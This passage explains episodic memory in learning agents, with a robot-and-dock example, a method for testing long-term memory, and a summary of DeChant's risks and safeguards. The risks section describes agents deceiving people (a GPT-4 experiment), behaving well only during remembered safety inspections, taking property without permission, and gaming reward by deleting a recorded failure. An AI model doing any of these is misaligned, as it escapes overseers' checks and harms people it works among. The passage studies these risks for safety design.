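Here a is the number of imaginary falls and b the number of imaginary safe crossings. If other docks have had about one fall in 10,000 crossings, the designer could set a = 1 and b = 9,999. The robot's fall then roughly doubles the estimated risk to 2 / 10,001, or about 1 in 5,000, instead of making another fall look certain.

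At that rate, a 20,000-point penalty for falling reduces the average return by 4 points per crossing, so the robot should give up a shortcut that gains 1 point. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the reduction is only 0.2 points, and the robot should keep using the dock. The calculation also requires a count of safe crossings, which a memory of failures such as FEMA's doesn't have.

Excessive caution can last a long time, because a robot that avoids the dock gets no evidence that its caution is excessive. If the long aisle takes 12 seconds longer, 100,000 unnecessary detours add 333 hours. If the robot avoids the dock only when the floor is wet, on 1% of trips, the added time drops to about 3 hours. But if water wasn't the cause, the robot will be in just as much danger on the other 99% of trips.

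### How to test a memory

A test can easily give an agent credit for a memory it doesn't have. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore compare two lengths. The first is the length K of the agent's context, in steps. The second is the delay ξ between an event and the decision that depends on it:

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

where the event starts at step t_e and lasts for Δt steps, and the agent makes the decision at step t_r. If ξ is no greater than K, the event is still in the agent's context. To test only long-term memory, K has to be smaller than the shortest delay in the task.

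They demonstrated the problem with an agent that combines soft actor-critic with a transformer. The agent saw an object at the start of a corridor and had to use that information at the end. With a context of 14 steps, it had a high success rate when the delays varied from 7 to 22 steps, but failed when every delay was 22 steps. The shorter corridors had hidden that it couldn't remember anything beyond its context.

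Cherepanov and colleagues test memory within one episode and leave episodic memory to future work, but the same principle applies to the robot's fall. If the robot's replay buffer holds 10,000 trips, a test 5,000 trips after the fall can't show whether the episodic memory or the buffer kept the robot off the dock. The test has to start after more than 10,000 safe trips, when the fall remains only in the episodic memory.

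The researchers should then train the policy until it favours the dock again, bring the robot to the corner, and compare its choices with the memory switched on and off. Without the extra training, both versions might avoid the dock because the weights had not drifted. They should count turns onto the dock rather than falls, because a few dozen visits can distinguish an 80% chance of turning from a 2% chance, whereas comparing the average returns of the two routes takes about 160,000 crossings. The test also needs a dock with a railing, because a robot that avoids every dock would otherwise get a perfect score.

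### Risks and safeguards

A memory detailed enough to explain a fall will also contain a lot about the people nearby. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, DeChant (2025) warns that companies or governments could search such records to spy on people. He also lists three ways memory could make an agent harder to control.

Episodic memory could help an agent deceive people over a long period, since the agent would have to keep track of what it has done and said. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was pressured to act illegally in a simulation and deceived people about three times as often when it could write notes to itself. However, those notes contained its reasoning about the current task, so this is only weak evidence about memories of past episodes.

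Memory could also help an agent work out its own situation. An agent that remembered earlier safety inspections might learn when they happen and behave well only then.

Finally, people may not be able to predict how an agent will use what it remembers. DeChant describes a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later asks it to bake, the robot might walk into the neighbour's flat and take some, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. These concerns are mostly predictions about future agents rather than reports of harm.

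DeChant also expects memory to have safety benefits. People can't watch everything an agent does, but they could check its records afterwards, and they need an accurate history to explain its actions. People could also withhold an agent's own past from it more easily than public facts, almost all of which it can look up if it has internet access.

Users could also warn the agent by adding records of bad episodes it never experienced. If 100 robots each crossed the dock 10,000 times, they would fall about 100 times in total. Sharing the record of the first fall could prevent most of the others, although a false record would mislead all 100 robots.

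He proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. The memories should be separable from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

The fourth principle is meant to stop the agent from gaming its reward. If the robot's reward depended on the number of falls in its memory, it could raise its reward by deleting a fall instead of avoiding one. Many current language agents would break this principle because they revise or delete their own notes. A designer could resolve the conflict by keeping a log of original trips that the agent can read but not change, and a separate set of lessons that it can revise. This would also protect the original evidence from the damage that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found.

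If a worker asks the company to erase a recording, the program also has to find every lesson based on it, which it can do only if each lesson links to its source. If the company has already trained the network on the recording, deleting the file doesn't remove its effect on the weights, and DeChant notes that methods for removing information from weights are not yet reliable.
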